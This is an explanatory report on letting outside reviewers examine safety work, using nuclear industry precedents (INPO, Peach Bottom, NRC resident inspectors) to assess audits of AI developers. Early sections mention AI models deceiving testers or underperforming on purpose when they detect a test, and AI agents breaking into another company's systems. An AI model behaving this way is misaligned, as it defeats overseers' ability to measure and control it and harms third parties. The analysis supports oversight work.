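# Letting outsiders criticise safety work: precedents from nuclear power, aviation, oil and chemicals for AI developers

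## What it means to let outsiders criticise safety work

In an outside review, people who are not an organisation's employees examine its safety work. Industries whose accidents can kill bystanders have been subject to such reviews for decades. Government inspectors keep offices inside nuclear power stations, auditors inspect airlines' manuals and hangars, and oil companies have opened their refineries to panels of experts. The operator is the company or agency that runs the hazardous system. Its relationship with its reviewers can range from a contract it can cancel to a legal obligation to accept review.

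AI developers have begun to accept outside review too. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, notes that several developers have voluntarily let outsiders examine models before release. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX went further and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) report that the six promised to run internal controls over what their models can do, keep the models from hacking into other systems, have independent auditors assess whether the models work as intended, and have an independent board committee review progress.

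### What there is to review

An AI developer's safety work starts with tests for dangerous abilities. Staff measure, for instance, how accurately a model can answer questions about synthesising biological or chemical agents. They then check the safeguards, such as the training that makes the model refuse these questions and the filters that screen what users type. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes a capability assessment and an assessment of mitigations, and internal teams carry out both. Security is a separate job. It mainly means guarding the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copies them can remove the safeguards.

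Developers use the results to help decide whether to release a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a written policy that ties release, safeguards and monitoring to risk thresholds, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think-tank analysis. Suppose a policy sets a threshold at the point where a model could give an amateur real help in growing a pathogen. The developer can release a model with ordinary safeguards if it tests below the threshold, but must otherwise add stronger ones or wait. The developer may also publish a risk report, which is an argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are and why its safeguards suffice.

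A reader can follow such an argument and still be unable to check it. Suppose the report gives a score of 30 per cent on a virology test. How well that score reflects the model's ability depends on whether the testers spent two months trying to draw the ability out of a version without safeguards or an afternoon with the version that customers get. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, that published material rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or reveals whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

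They expect published material to become even less informative, for four reasons. Developers may use their most dangerous systems only in-house, or give versions with fewer guardrails to selected customers, so tests of the public product miss them. Developers also hold back details that would help criminals, as they already do with parts of their analysis of chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. When several models work together, the final output reveals less about how they reached it. And a capable model may deceive its testers or underperform on purpose, which is easier if it can detect that it is being tested. IAPS calls this ability evaluation awareness and describes it as increasingly common.

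Some of this secrecy is legitimate, so publishing more is not enough, and someone has to inspect the work inside the company. The developer's own staff do this, but they work for a firm that earns money by releasing models, and Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early. Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored security concerns raised by its staff months before its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Executives had also called for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. The public learned of this from internal emails that reached the newspaper.

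### Inspection, audit and peer evaluation

An inspection is a review by a government body with the legal power to enter a site and enforce rules. For example, a federal inspector can walk into a reactor's control room, and her agency can fine the owner for what she finds. An audit is a review against a written standard or the operator's own claims, usually by a hired or accredited body, as when an accounting firm checks a listed company's books against the accounting rules. In a peer evaluation, the reviewers are experts from other operators in the same industry. For example, a shift supervisor from one nuclear plant may watch the crews at another, which US operators arrange through their Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

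For AI, the choice among government inspectors, private auditors and peer evaluators depends a good deal on who has the expertise. Most expertise in the safety of the most advanced models sits inside the companies that build them, as an opinion writer in Fortune (2026) observed while arguing for the FRONTIER Act, a bill to create independent oversight. A government inspectorate would have to hire and keep these experts. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can do so at the necessary scale and speed, and they prefer private auditors under public supervision. Peer evaluators would have the expertise, but they would work for competing companies.

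An audit can mean verifying that a developer's claims are true or evaluating its systems and practices against a standard. A developer that has claimed little can pass verification with little effort. That is harder with evaluation, but evaluation needs a standard, and Brundage and colleagues concede that no generally accepted criteria for advanced AI are detailed enough yet. The accord describes an auditor who assesses whether a system works as its designers intended, which is closer to verification than to evaluation.

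### Access and authority

Access covers what a reviewer may see, enter and test, what they may ask, and whom they may interview. Authority covers what a reviewer can make happen, from publishing a criticism to ordering a shutdown. An operator can grant a reviewer extensive access without any authority, or the reverse.

A hypothetical fertiliser plant has two outside reviewers. Alder, an engineer, can go anywhere in the plant. She reads the maintenance logs, talks to the night shift without a manager present, and discovers that a relief valve on the ammonia tank has been stuck since spring. Her contract requires her to report her findings only to the plant manager, who files them and does nothing. Birch works for the county and can close the plant, but he may look only at the forms the plant sends him, which list the valve as working. The valve stays stuck because neither reviewer has both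 access to the plant and the authority to act on what they find.

Outside reviewers can have different degrees of access to an AI model. At the lowest level, they can only type questions and read the answers, as a customer does. With deeper access, they can examine the weights, train the model further to see what it will then do, or test a version without guardrails to learn how much harm it could do if the guardrails failed. Access to the company is separate, and includes incident reports, meeting notes, records of decisions and interviews with staff.

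Brundage and colleagues sort audits by depth into four "AI Assurance Levels" and estimate what an auditor could detect at each. At level one, the auditor spends a few weeks and takes the company's statements largely at face value. This auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but would miss a gap between what the company's documents describe and what its staff do. A level-two audit takes months and rests mainly on direct evidence, so it can expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but a company that set out to deceive the auditor could still succeed. Levels three and four are meant to catch deliberate concealment. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged level three very difficult at best and level four infeasible.

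Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, range from $300,000–600,000 for a level-one audit to several million dollars a year for the highest level. These fees would hardly deter companies that spend billions on computing.

The levels grade how far anyone can trust a finding. They don't specify what the company must do about it, so an auditor at level four could in principle discover a serious danger and be unable to delay the release.

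### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

The terms of a review decide how much access and authority the reviewer really has. Five questions bring them out:

1. Who picks the reviewer, and who pays?
2. What may the reviewer see?
3. Who hears the findings?
4. What happens if the operator ignores them?
5. Can the operator withdraw?

Who picks and pays the reviewer matters even when nobody is corrupt. Brundage and colleagues want no auditor's fee to depend on the result, but add that this is not enough, since an auditor may still suspect that the next contract depends on a friendly report. The audience matters because publicity gives a reviewer some authority. If Alder had been free to publish, the plant's insurer and neighbours would have read about the valve, and the manager would have found it harder to file her findings away. The operator's power to end the review matters too, because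 a reviewer who can soon be dismissed has a reason to be tactful. The accord's pledges remain voluntary, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so its signatories can still withdraw.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from evaluators and researchers with more than 100 signatories, sets out a similar list of what outside evaluators need to work inside an AI company. No developer should own the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or pay it according to its findings. The evaluator should have the same access as a senior employee doing comparable work, a direct line to the board, and the right to publish after limited redaction. Companies should also take in several evaluators and let them disclose where they disagree.

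The letter covers the last two questions less fully. Its signatories ask for protection against retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report, and they want conditions like theirs to become enforceable eventually. But none of the five conditions requires a company to act on an evaluator's findings or forbids it from ending the arrangement.

### Why an operator would agree

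One reason an operator may accept review voluntarily is fear of an accident at another company. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Brundage and colleagues cite it as an example of an accident that can set back an entire industry, including its safer companies. A careful operator cannot protect itself against this by being more careful. It can try to get its rivals reviewed, but that usually means accepting review itself. A company that stays out avoids the burden of review and still benefits from the reputation the others have built.

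Insurers and customers have more ordinary reasons to want outside assessments. Some insurers exclude all harm from AI because they cannot quantify it, and audits could give them the data to do so. A hospital or a bank that wants to use a model cannot examine it the way its developer can, and would rather rely on one shared assessment than commission its own. Nine countries and the European Union cooperate on testing AI through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) makes a similar case, calling outside evaluators crucial to trusted adoption.

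Companies also face the threat of law. An industry that visibly polices itself may delay legislation or influence its terms. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for a federal law, which President Trump opposes and on which Congress is deadlocked. Companies can be sued even without a new law. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. In court, a company could use an independent audit as some evidence that it took reasonable care.

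Operators have occasionally wanted safety to be regulated by law. Brundage and colleagues recount that leaders of the young American aviation industry championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed the aeroplane would not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards.

These motives lead to different kinds of review. A company that fears a rival's accident needs reviewers who would find the rival's safety problems, while one that mainly wants to reassure customers or head off action by Congress may be content with a certificate.

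### Formality and leaks

The most common suspicion about outside review is that it becomes a formality. Even Brundage and colleagues, who want AI audits, worry that they could become a "checkbox exercise". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors; she runs a firm that sells such audits, so she has a commercial interest in the answer. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's plans for independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight.

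The forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* is harsher. It argues that evaluations make sense only where regulations require both outside audits and action after a worrying result. It also claims that no such regulations exist, and that work on evaluations draws effort away from getting them passed.

There is evidence that findings can lead to action even without compulsion. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) conclude that industry consortia were key to making aviation and nuclear power safer. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes tested AI models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. But fixing a flaw is much easier for a developer than cancelling a launch, so we can learn little from these examples about whether a developer would cancel one if a finding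 called for it.

Operators, in turn, suspect that reviewers leak secrets. Deep access exposes trade secrets and, in AI, model weights that a foreign state might want to steal. An auditor who works for several developers might also carry ideas from one to another. Companies in other fields manage such risks with contracts and physical controls. During a merger, for example, a "clean team" reads the confidential papers and stays out of decisions in which that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could likewise work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, has tried out a system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that protects each side's secrets during a test, though so far only on small models outside commercial use.

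Auditors also have secrets to protect, because a developer that saw the test questions could train its model to answer them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on the questions without the auditor's consent. Confidentiality can also become a pretext for withholding findings, because whoever decides what is too sensitive to publish controls what the public learns. The AI Evaluator Forum would therefore put a time limit on redactions and allow them only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, though intellectual property alone could justify many redactions.

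## US nuclear operators evaluating one another: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

INPO is a private, non-profit body in Atlanta. Every company licensed to run a commercial nuclear power station in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, INPO sends a team to each station and grades the station from 1 to 5. Some of the team members work at other stations. INPO cannot fine a company or close a station. Its members have let these teams in for more than forty years, so INPO is a good test of how much a reviewer can do with wide access but no legal authority.

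### Three Mile Island

After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. The commission wanted the government to prescribe strict standards, but its first recommendation, addressed to the industry, was that the utilities also "set and police" their own standards of excellence. The utilities founded INPO in December 1979, two months after that recommendation. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter by the national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, recounts this history. That commission was looking for a model for offshore drilling.

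Before the accident the utilities had rarely acted together. The chapter quotes the political scientist Joseph Rees, who found that officials remembered each company as an "island unto itself". But they had a great deal to lose together. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, counts 237 plants that utilities ordered between 1965 and 1978, and 97 that they cancelled. Ellis, a former president of INPO, attributes INPO's success partly to the shared crisis, the strong leadership of W. S. Lee of Duke Power, and an "ultimatum" that made membership mandatory. No law required companies to join, so INPO was voluntary for the industry as a whole, but a single company had much less choice.

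Ellis also names conditions that made it easier for utilities to inspect one another. The utilities served separate regions and competed little. They also ran almost identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect, so an engineer from another company could spend two weeks in a control room and learn hardly anything that could hurt the plant's owner.

### Who runs it and who pays

INPO describes its current practice in its own chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the government regulator, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published in May 2026. INPO has 22 members and a budget of about $110 million, most of it from dues based on how many sites and reactors each member has. The board, made up of the members' chief executives and INPO's own, elects INPO's president and approves the dues.

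About 375 people work at INPO. About 305 are permanent employees, and most of the rest are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. INPO also expected the industry to lend it 650 people for short assignments in 2025. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, INPO has avoided the shortage of expertise common among government inspectors because it matches the industry's salaries.

The operators therefore both pay and supervise their reviewers. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has asked whether this compromises INPO's impartiality and criticised it for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough. INPO points to its advisory council of 10 to 15 people from outside the industry and its policy of not promoting nuclear power in public or to legislators.

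The pooled funding is probably a better safeguard than either. A utility with a bad grade cannot hire a friendlier reviewer, and the other chief executives on the board share the risk of an accident at its plant, so they have good reason to want INPO to be hard on it. But pooled funding offers no protection when all the members want the same thing. If every utility found a standard too expensive, nobody on the board would have an obvious reason to defend it.

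### One evaluation from start to finish

INPO evaluates plants against a written standard, the "performance objectives and criteria", which it drafts with its members. The standard often goes beyond federal rules. For example, a federal inspector might check that enough licensed operators are on shift, while an INPO evaluator would also watch whether the supervisor corrects an operator who skips a step. Ellis compares the standard to an open-book quiz because every plant can read it in advance.

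The full team has about 20 people. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, a third are permanent INPO inspectors and a third are on long-term loan from utilities. The others come from their own plants for this one visit, and none of them may work for the utility under review. The team spends two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site and one week writing the report. It may spend a sixth week going over the report with INPO's president.

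On site, the evaluators mostly watch people work, covering operations, maintenance, engineering, chemistry, radiation protection, training, fire protection and emergency preparedness. They put operating crews through emergencies in a simulator and, where they can, attend start-ups, shutdowns, refuelling and drills. They also look at habits across departments, such as whether staff learn from the plant's mistakes.

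Where the plant falls short, the team writes what INPO calls an "area for improvement", which sets out the gap and its causes. Some old field notes are public because a senior executive of Philadelphia Electric sent them to the NRC (Austin, 1988). In one 1985 finding, the evaluator wrote that managers and supervisors at the company's Peach Bottom station did too little day-to-day monitoring and coaching of staff. He recommended that they observe operations and maintenance frequently and follow up to make sure problems were fixed. According to an accompanying note, INPO had made a related finding the year before.

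The evaluation ends with an exit meeting, at which INPO briefs the utility's chief executive in person. The team can add comments there that are too subjective for the report, often hunches about problems that have not yet affected performance. The chief executive also learns the plant's grade, which ranges from 1 (excellent) to 5 (the margin to nuclear safety is substantially reduced). INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) traces the grades to a 1983 workshop for chief executives, who wanted to know more precisely how their plants compared.

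The utility must then respond in writing to each area for improvement and commit to specific corrections, which go into the final report. The next team checks whether the corrections worked. Between visits, an INPO employee responsible for about six stations follows their operating data and sends each one a summary twice a quarter. Stations whose performance is declining get more attention, and the worst need a recovery plan. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an INPO executive said that just under 70 per cent of stations were in the category with the lightest monitoring. INPO wants to raise that to 90 per cent by 2030.

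Since 2021 INPO has alternated full reviews, which now involve 18 to 25 people, with smaller visits halfway between them. The smaller visits have a basic team of four, which INPO enlarges for weaker stations. This saves good plants a lot of trouble, but it also makes INPO rely more on the plants' own data to notice when a good one starts to decline.

### Why a chief executive listens

Every year, usually in November, INPO holds a conference for the industry's chief executives. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, INPO's president takes the chief executives into a room without anyone else and shows them the grade of every site. Anyone whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. Around 2010, about 40 per cent of sites had a 1, the best grade, 40 to 50 per cent had a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or 4. At the larger dinner, INPO names only the plants with a 1. A former nuclear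 executive compared being named to winning an Academy Award. Other chief executives may offer to lend a struggling plant some of their own people.

Grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which is owned by the utilities it covers, insures them against plant damage, decontamination costs and lost power. It sees INPO's evaluations and charges less for sites with top grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and NEIL's board would soon discuss dropping the utility.

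*Changing Business as Usual* calls this a "tremendous financial incentive". The threat of losing cover probably matters more than the discount. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2001) for a Texas station set an annual premium of $1,323,600 and allowed the insurer to charge up to five times that amount on top. Jeff Place, the executive Gallier interviewed, says recovering from a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. A discount on one such policy is small by comparison, though utilities buy other cover as well.

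Utilities also have to pay for one another's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, private insurance pays the public's claims first. World Nuclear News' *US nuclear liability premiums adjusted* gives the 2013 limit of that insurance as $375 million per accident. If claims exceed it, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute, whoever was at fault. Under the 2013 rates, they could owe at most $121.3 million per reactor, or some $12.6 billion for about 104 reactors. A company with ten reactors could therefore have owed $1.2 billion for an accident at another company's plant. NRC (1997) gave the earlier maximum as $75.5 million per reactor. The NRC must adjust the maximum for inflation at least every five years, so it is higher now than in 2013.

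This charge does not depend on how well a company runs its own reactors, so a good grade does not lower it. But it gives each company a financial reason to care about the other companies' grades. The Act also caps operators' total liability, which weakens this incentive somewhat.

The last source of pressure is the NRC, which can order a reactor to close. If INPO finds something that a utility is legally required to report, it tells the utility first, and makes sure the NRC finds out if the utility doesn't report it. INPO and the NRC are formally linked in one area, training, where the NRC accepts programmes approved by INPO's accrediting board as meeting the NRC's own rule.

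INPO can sanction a member that ignores it. Its president speaks to the company's chief executive, then if necessary to the company's board. In some cases the company has had to appear before INPO's board. As a final step, INPO can suspend the company's membership, which would make insurance hard to get, but as of 2007 it had never done so.

### Peach Bottom

The best public record of these pressures concerns Philadelphia Electric's two-reactor Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania, where they failed for more than two years. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent a committee of the company's board a twelve-page letter recounting INPO's dealings with management step by step. Pate had an interest in showing that INPO had given ample warning, but Austin, who forwarded the letter to the NRC, did not dispute the chronology and accepted that the company's responses had been inadequate.

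In December 1984 INPO's team found clear evidence of decline and told the chief executive and the chief operating officer at the exit meeting. INPO's notes describe managers and supervisors who would not confront or correct poor work. Plant managers believed headquarters might overrule them if they enforced high standards.

INPO brought the next evaluation forward to December 1985. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards at the station were "unacceptably low", and INPO rated the station 5. Management was so defensive at the exit meeting that INPO sent a special letter. In April 1986 a small team returned to check on progress. Pate also met the two executives privately that month, after operators mishandled the reactor's control rods, and he wrote again in May.

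The NRC was worried too. In June 1986 it issued an assessment that criticised the company's management for complacency and defensiveness, and in November the NRC's chairman met the company's chief executive privately. INPO evaluated the station again that autumn, saw some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down because six General Electric engineers had reported that operators were sleeping on shift. The utility had hired the engineers in late 1986 to make the control-room crews more professional. The engineers first told the utility's managers what they had seen, and went to the NRC when that did not help.

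*Changing Business as Usual* gives INPO more credit than this, saying that INPO's inspectors reported employees sleeping on the job and that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown. Pate's chronology supports neither point, and mentions sleeping operators only from the shutdown onwards. INPO had seen that nobody was supervising the crews properly, but the reports of what the crews were doing came from people who worked beside them every day.

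INPO became harsher after the plant closed. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the company's board that the company's recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that its basic approach had not changed and any improvements were unlikely to last. In September INPO rated the station 5 again. At the exit meeting in October, the company's chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

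INPO also had trouble getting at the facts. The company had interviewed dozens of people about the sleeping, and in early December its executives refused to let INPO read the interviews. Pate insisted, and they eventually let one INPO manager read them at headquarters. One witness described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep, and others described video games and rubber-band fights.

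In his letter of January 1988, Pate called the crews' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". But he blamed headquarters, where nobody appeared to have been held accountable, while operators and plant managers had lost their jobs. He asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs too, and *Changing Business as Usual* dates INPO's reputation for "clout" to that time.

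### Peer pressure without a regulator

In the 27 months before Peach Bottom was shut down, INPO tried early evaluations, its lowest grade (a 5), private meetings and a series of letters. The plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, responded with two improvement programmes and a change of senior managers, but operators were still sleeping on shift in early 1987. *Changing Business as Usual* states that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but it did not do so at Peach Bottom, where the NRC ordered the shutdown more than fourteen months after INPO had told the owner about the grade. No plant seems to have received a 5 since the late 1980s, so nobody knows whether the grade would lead to a shutdown today.

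INPO understood early that the trouble started at headquarters, but it could not make headquarters act. Its criticism had much more influence once the plant was shut and the owner needed the NRC's permission to restart. The NRC did not do especially well either. It had known of serious management problems for months but acted only after a tip. Without the engineers, INPO and the NRC would have learnt about the sleeping later or not at all.

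Peach Bottom is only one case, so it cannot settle how much INPO achieves by itself, and it is probably unrepresentative. When a utility quietly fixes its problems after a bad exit meeting, there is no public letter to record it, and there may have been many such utilities. Still, Ellis, who ran INPO, calls self-regulation "not sufficient", and the Peach Bottom case supports his view.

It would therefore be a mistake for the NRC to withdraw because INPO is doing well, but it has moved somewhat in that direction. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (GAO, 1991), a review by Congress's audit office, reports that in 1982 the NRC cut one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. The review otherwise found no evidence that the NRC was then using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. *A critical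 moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, now justifies plans for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Nieh also calls INPO's process "way more intrusive" than anything the NRC does. He may be right about that, but INPO was also very intrusive at Peach Bottom, and that was not enough to fix the plant's problems.

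Membership may also become less universal. Dozens of new companies, many of them founded by technology entrepreneurs, want to build reactors. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors was in INPO's programme for suppliers. Another hoped to join, and several said that they might or that it was too early to decide. Most of these companies have never built a reactor, so they have not yet had to look for insurance or face a room of fellow chief executives. An accident at one of their plants would hurt the older utilities even if the company had not joined INPO.

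The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which the industry set up after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, extends peer evaluation to other countries. It has four regional centres, and INPO runs the one in Atlanta. WANO's review teams use much the same methods and standards as INPO's. But no single regulator or insurer backs WANO, and utilities outside the United States voluntarily follow INPO's rules on monitoring and intervention. WANO is also about ten years younger than INPO, has different resources, and has only recently begun to adopt the kind of continuous monitoring INPO started in 2014. American export controls have limited what INPO can share with it.

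### The performance record

American reactors run far better than they did when INPO began. In the early 1980s, according to INPO, a typical plant produced 63 per cent of what it could have produced at full power all year, a measure called the capacity factor, and had about six automatic emergency shutdowns, or scrams, a year. By 2007 the median capacity factor was above 91 per cent and most plants had no automatic scrams in a year. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had each fallen to a seventh of the earlier level. For the end of 2024 INPO gives a median above 93 per cent, but this is for the capability factor, a slightly different measure that excludes losses beyond the plant's control.

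Scrams rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years at record lows. INPO wants to halve the number of "consequential events", its term for possible precursors of something worse, from its 2021 level. In January 2025 INPO admitted in its chapter of the NRC report that this "is proving to be challenging". A year later Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten its target every year.

It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed to the improvement. Every American utility joined, so there are no similar plants outside INPO for comparison. The NRC also oversaw the same plants throughout, and utilities had commercial reasons to improve, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut. Place himself gives the utilities most of the credit and shares the rest among INPO, the insurer, the industry's research institute and others. Camacho cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute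 of Technology that modelled INPO's effect on the fleet and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. That is some evidence of an effect, but it depends on assumptions about what would have happened without INPO.

The figures also measure reliability better than they measure the risk of a catastrophe. A plant can run for months without a scram while a serious fault develops, as happened at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where corrosion had eaten into the lid of the reactor vessel by 2002. I am confident that INPO helped utilities run their plants more reliably, but less confident about how much it reduced the chance of another meltdown.

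### Secret reports

INPO's evaluations are confidential and go to the utility and the insurer. GAO found that the NRC's inspectors at each plant must read them but may not take a copy or use them as a basis for regulatory action. Because the NRC has no copy, people cannot get the evaluations by requesting government records under the Freedom of Information Act.

Outsiders therefore cannot check the grades, so they cannot tell whether 80 to 90 per cent of sites get a 1 or a 2 because the sites are excellent or because the graders are lenient. INPO reports that the share has stayed fairly constant while its standards have risen, but only its members and a few others could verify that.

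INPO's secrecy has also reduced what the NRC publishes. INPO sends its members reports on incidents that could recur elsewhere, and the NRC publishes similar notices, about 90 a year at the time of GAO's review. In about a dozen cases over two years, the NRC dropped a notice because INPO had already warned the industry, so the public did not get the warning. One dropped notice concerned relief valves with wrong settings at three plants. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless, but acknowledged that many of the underlying facts were public anyway because utilities must report such events to the NRC.

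INPO officials defended its secrecy by telling GAO that people would speak less openly if their words might become public. They said utilities would become defensive and aim to meet the rules instead of exceeding them. INPO would also start to look like a regulator, they said, and members would treat it as one.

This argument reached the courts after a public-interest group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked in 1984 for the incident reports that INPO had given the NRC. INPO had compiled them from frank comments by plant employees and supplied them on condition that the NRC kept them private. The trial court ruled that the NRC could withhold the reports, but in 1991 a panel of appeal judges reversed that ruling (Department of Justice, *Significant New Decisions*, 1991). The full D.C. Circuit appeals court then took the case and ruled for INPO by seven judges to four in *Critical Mass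 Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992). The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

The majority held that information a company gives the government voluntarily is confidential if the company would not normally publish it. For information a company must hand over, the judges kept an older, stricter test, which allows secrecy only if disclosure is shown to be likely to cause harm. An industry could therefore keep its safety reports secret more easily if it volunteered them than if it had to submit them.

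Peach Bottom gives only limited support to the argument that confidentiality encourages candour. Philadelphia Electric's managers were defensive even in private, and secrecy let them ignore two years of warnings with little consequence. A company like that might have responded sooner to a public rating of 5. At better-run utilities, however, staff may tell a visiting engineer about a near miss because the conversation is confidential, and INPO gets much of its information from such conversations.

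That is a good reason to protect what a shift worker tells an evaluator, but a weaker reason to hide the grade, which doesn't reveal what anyone said. INPO could reply that if grades were public, utilities would put their effort into contesting them or rehearsing for the visit. Utilities may already do some of this, since the grade affects their insurance premiums and their rivals' chief executives all see it.

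## Government inspectors stationed at reactors

The NRC has the legal power that INPO lacks, and it keeps its own staff, called resident inspectors, at every operating nuclear power station in the United States. Few outside reviewers have this combination of access and authority. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. The damage had developed over years, and resident inspectors had worked at the plant throughout.

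### Living next to the plant

Until the 1970s, inspectors travelled to reactors from regional offices. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, the NRC's predecessor began trying out on-site inspectors in 1974, and the NRC assigned 20 of them to plants in 1978. The accident at Three Mile Island sped up the programme, and by 1981 every operating site had resident inspectors. In the NRC's *Briefing on Inspection Criteria, Evolution of Assessment, and SALP System* (1996), a senior official recalled that inspectors in the early days could walk along a safety system and find valves in the wrong position. Such crude errors became rarer as operators improved.

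The NRC generally assigns two resident inspectors to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. They read the control-room log, watch operators at work, observe tests and repairs, and check whether the plant has fixed the problems it has recorded. Employees can bring them safety concerns in private. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to inspect areas such as fire protection and security.

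A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.70, requires operators to open their records, premises and activities to inspection. Resident inspectors get "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees, once they meet the site's rules on identification, security and radiation. The operator must also give them a rent-free office where nobody can see or overhear them. Employees may not tell one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to, so a crew that is breaking the rules has less time to hide it.

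Residents usually live in the same towns as the people they inspect. The NRC discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees and makes them disclose existing relationships. It also limits how long they can stay at one plant, in case they become too close to its staff or too used to how it operates. In the 1990s the limit was five years. The NRC thought this had helped to keep residents objective, although it was preparing to try a seven-year limit (NRC 1997).

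In September 2025 the NRC's commissioners raised the limit on how long residents can stay in one post from seven years to ten. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025) attributes the change to continued difficulty in filling the posts. Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, explained that the old limit put people off because it forced residents to move at least every seven years. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, reports that seven resident offices fell below 90 per cent staffing that year, although this was an improvement.

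Longer assignments have advantages. An inspector in her eighth year at a plant knows which pump has always been noisy, and longer stays may leave fewer posts empty. But in their decision, the commissioners asked their staff to study only the effect on recruitment and retention, not the effect on objectivity. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) has meanwhile investigated inconsistencies in the agency's guidance on residents' assignments and objectivity.

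### From a finding to a shutdown

Until 2000 the NRC graded plants under a system that many people considered subjective and inconsistent. The system was also slow to reveal problems. At the 1996 briefing the NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, asked why the agency's assessments had not given earlier warning of problems at several reactors. The replacement, the Reactor Oversight Process, was supposed to make grading more objective by basing it on measurements and estimates of risk.

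The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) Reactor Oversight Process covers seven areas, called cornerstones, which include preventing the events that start accidents, keeping safety equipment ready and maintaining the barriers that hold radiation in. A plant's grades come from performance indicators, which the operator reports every quarter, and from findings by the NRC's own inspectors. On one indicator, a reactor keeps the best grade, green, if it has no more than three unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. Inspectors first decide whether a problem is serious enough to document and then how much it mattered.

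For most equipment, the NRC rates a finding by how much the problem raised the chance of damage to the reactor core. A finding is green if the increase is below one in a million per year, white up to one in 100,000, yellow up to one in 10,000, and red above that. For example, a broken pump that would add 20 in a million to the risk over a full year adds 5 in a million if it is broken for three months, which makes the finding white. The NRC uses decision charts for subjects where the risk is hard to express as a probability, such as emergency planning.

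The NRC then looks up the colours in a table, the Action Matrix, to choose its response. NRC (2017) explains that a single white grade is enough to trigger an extra inspection into the cause. In outline, the table works as follows:

| Column | The NRC's name for it | Typical reason | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Licensee response | Everything is green | Ordinary "baseline" inspection |
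| 2 | Regulatory response | One or two white grades | Extra inspection of the cause |
| 3 | Degraded performance | A yellow grade, or several whites in one area | Broader extra inspection |
| 4 | Multiple/repetitive degraded cornerstone | A red grade, several yellows, or a problem that persists | Large team inspection, with headquarters involved |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | The NRC no longer trusts the plant to operate safely | Shutdown |

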